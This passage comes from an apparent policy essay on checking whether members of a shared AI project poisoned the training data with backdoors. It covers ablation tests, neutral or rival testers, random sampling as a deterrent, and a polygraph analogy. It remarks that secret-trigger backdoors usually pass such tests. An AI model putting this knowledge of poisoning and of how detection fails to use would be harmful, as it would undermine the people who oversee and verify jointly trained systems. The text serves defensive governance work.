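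An outside body has less reason to protect a member, but it needs computers that everyone trusts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers partly repeating AI training in a shared data centre, perhaps built in a neutral country. Any of the many companies that make the centre's chips and other parts could have hidden a weakness in them, and establishing mutual trust in the hardware might take years. At first, an outside body would be better suited to a more modest role, such as measuring the test's error rates on planted backdoors. There is a precedent in the National Academies' *Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), where the committee wanted an impartial organisation with no part in detecting deception to run much of the research.

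Rival members could also run the test in parallel. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, lets the United States and China each verify compliance independently, while a joint technical body gives both countries all its information. In a joint project, two members that distrust each other could each train the models and write their own questions. If both then flag institute 7, a dishonest operator is an unlikely explanation. But both runs use the same text, so they don't rule out the innocent explanations. This option also doubles the compute and gives two governments everyone's data.

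A mix of joint training and separate testing seems best for most projects. The joint team trains the ablation models once and keeps records that others can check. Rival members receive the finished models, but not the data, and test them separately. Testing takes little compute, and neither rival has to show the other its questions. The models may still reveal some of their training text, so the most sensitive text would need more protection.

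Rivals have built such checks together before. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested ways to monitor underground nuclear explosions by their seismic waves in 1988. Members could likewise practise leave-one-contributor-out tests on deliberately planted backdoors before anyone's reputation is at stake.

### Random tests as a deterrent

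A project that cannot test every member can test a few at random. If it draws three of its ten members for each new joint model, it needs four small models instead of eleven. If the test catches 60% of tampering, a dishonest member has an 18% chance of being flagged each time, and a 45% chance of being flagged at least once over three joint models.

The draw must happen after all members have delivered their data, or members who weren't drawn could add poison safely. It should also set the size of the ablation models and the amount of training text, so that nobody can tailor the amount of poison to a small sample.

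Banerjee and Aarne think that the risk of diplomatic consequences and retaliation if they are discovered restrains states from attacking AI companies. An unreliable test may or may not add to that fear. The National Research Council thought polygraph screening probably deterred some spies, but found strikingly little scientific evidence about what produces deterrence. It expected the effect to be stronger when people are unsure how strict the test is, and much weaker if they know that nobody ever fails.

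Polygraphs may also deter people who overestimate them, but a state's own experts can read the research on ablation models and will know that a backdoor with a secret trigger usually passes the test. They will also know that a flag doesn't prove intent, so their government can blame a hacker. The project can make that excuse less useful by agreeing in advance to remove harmful data whoever is to blame. An attacker might then escape punishment but would still lose the backdoor.
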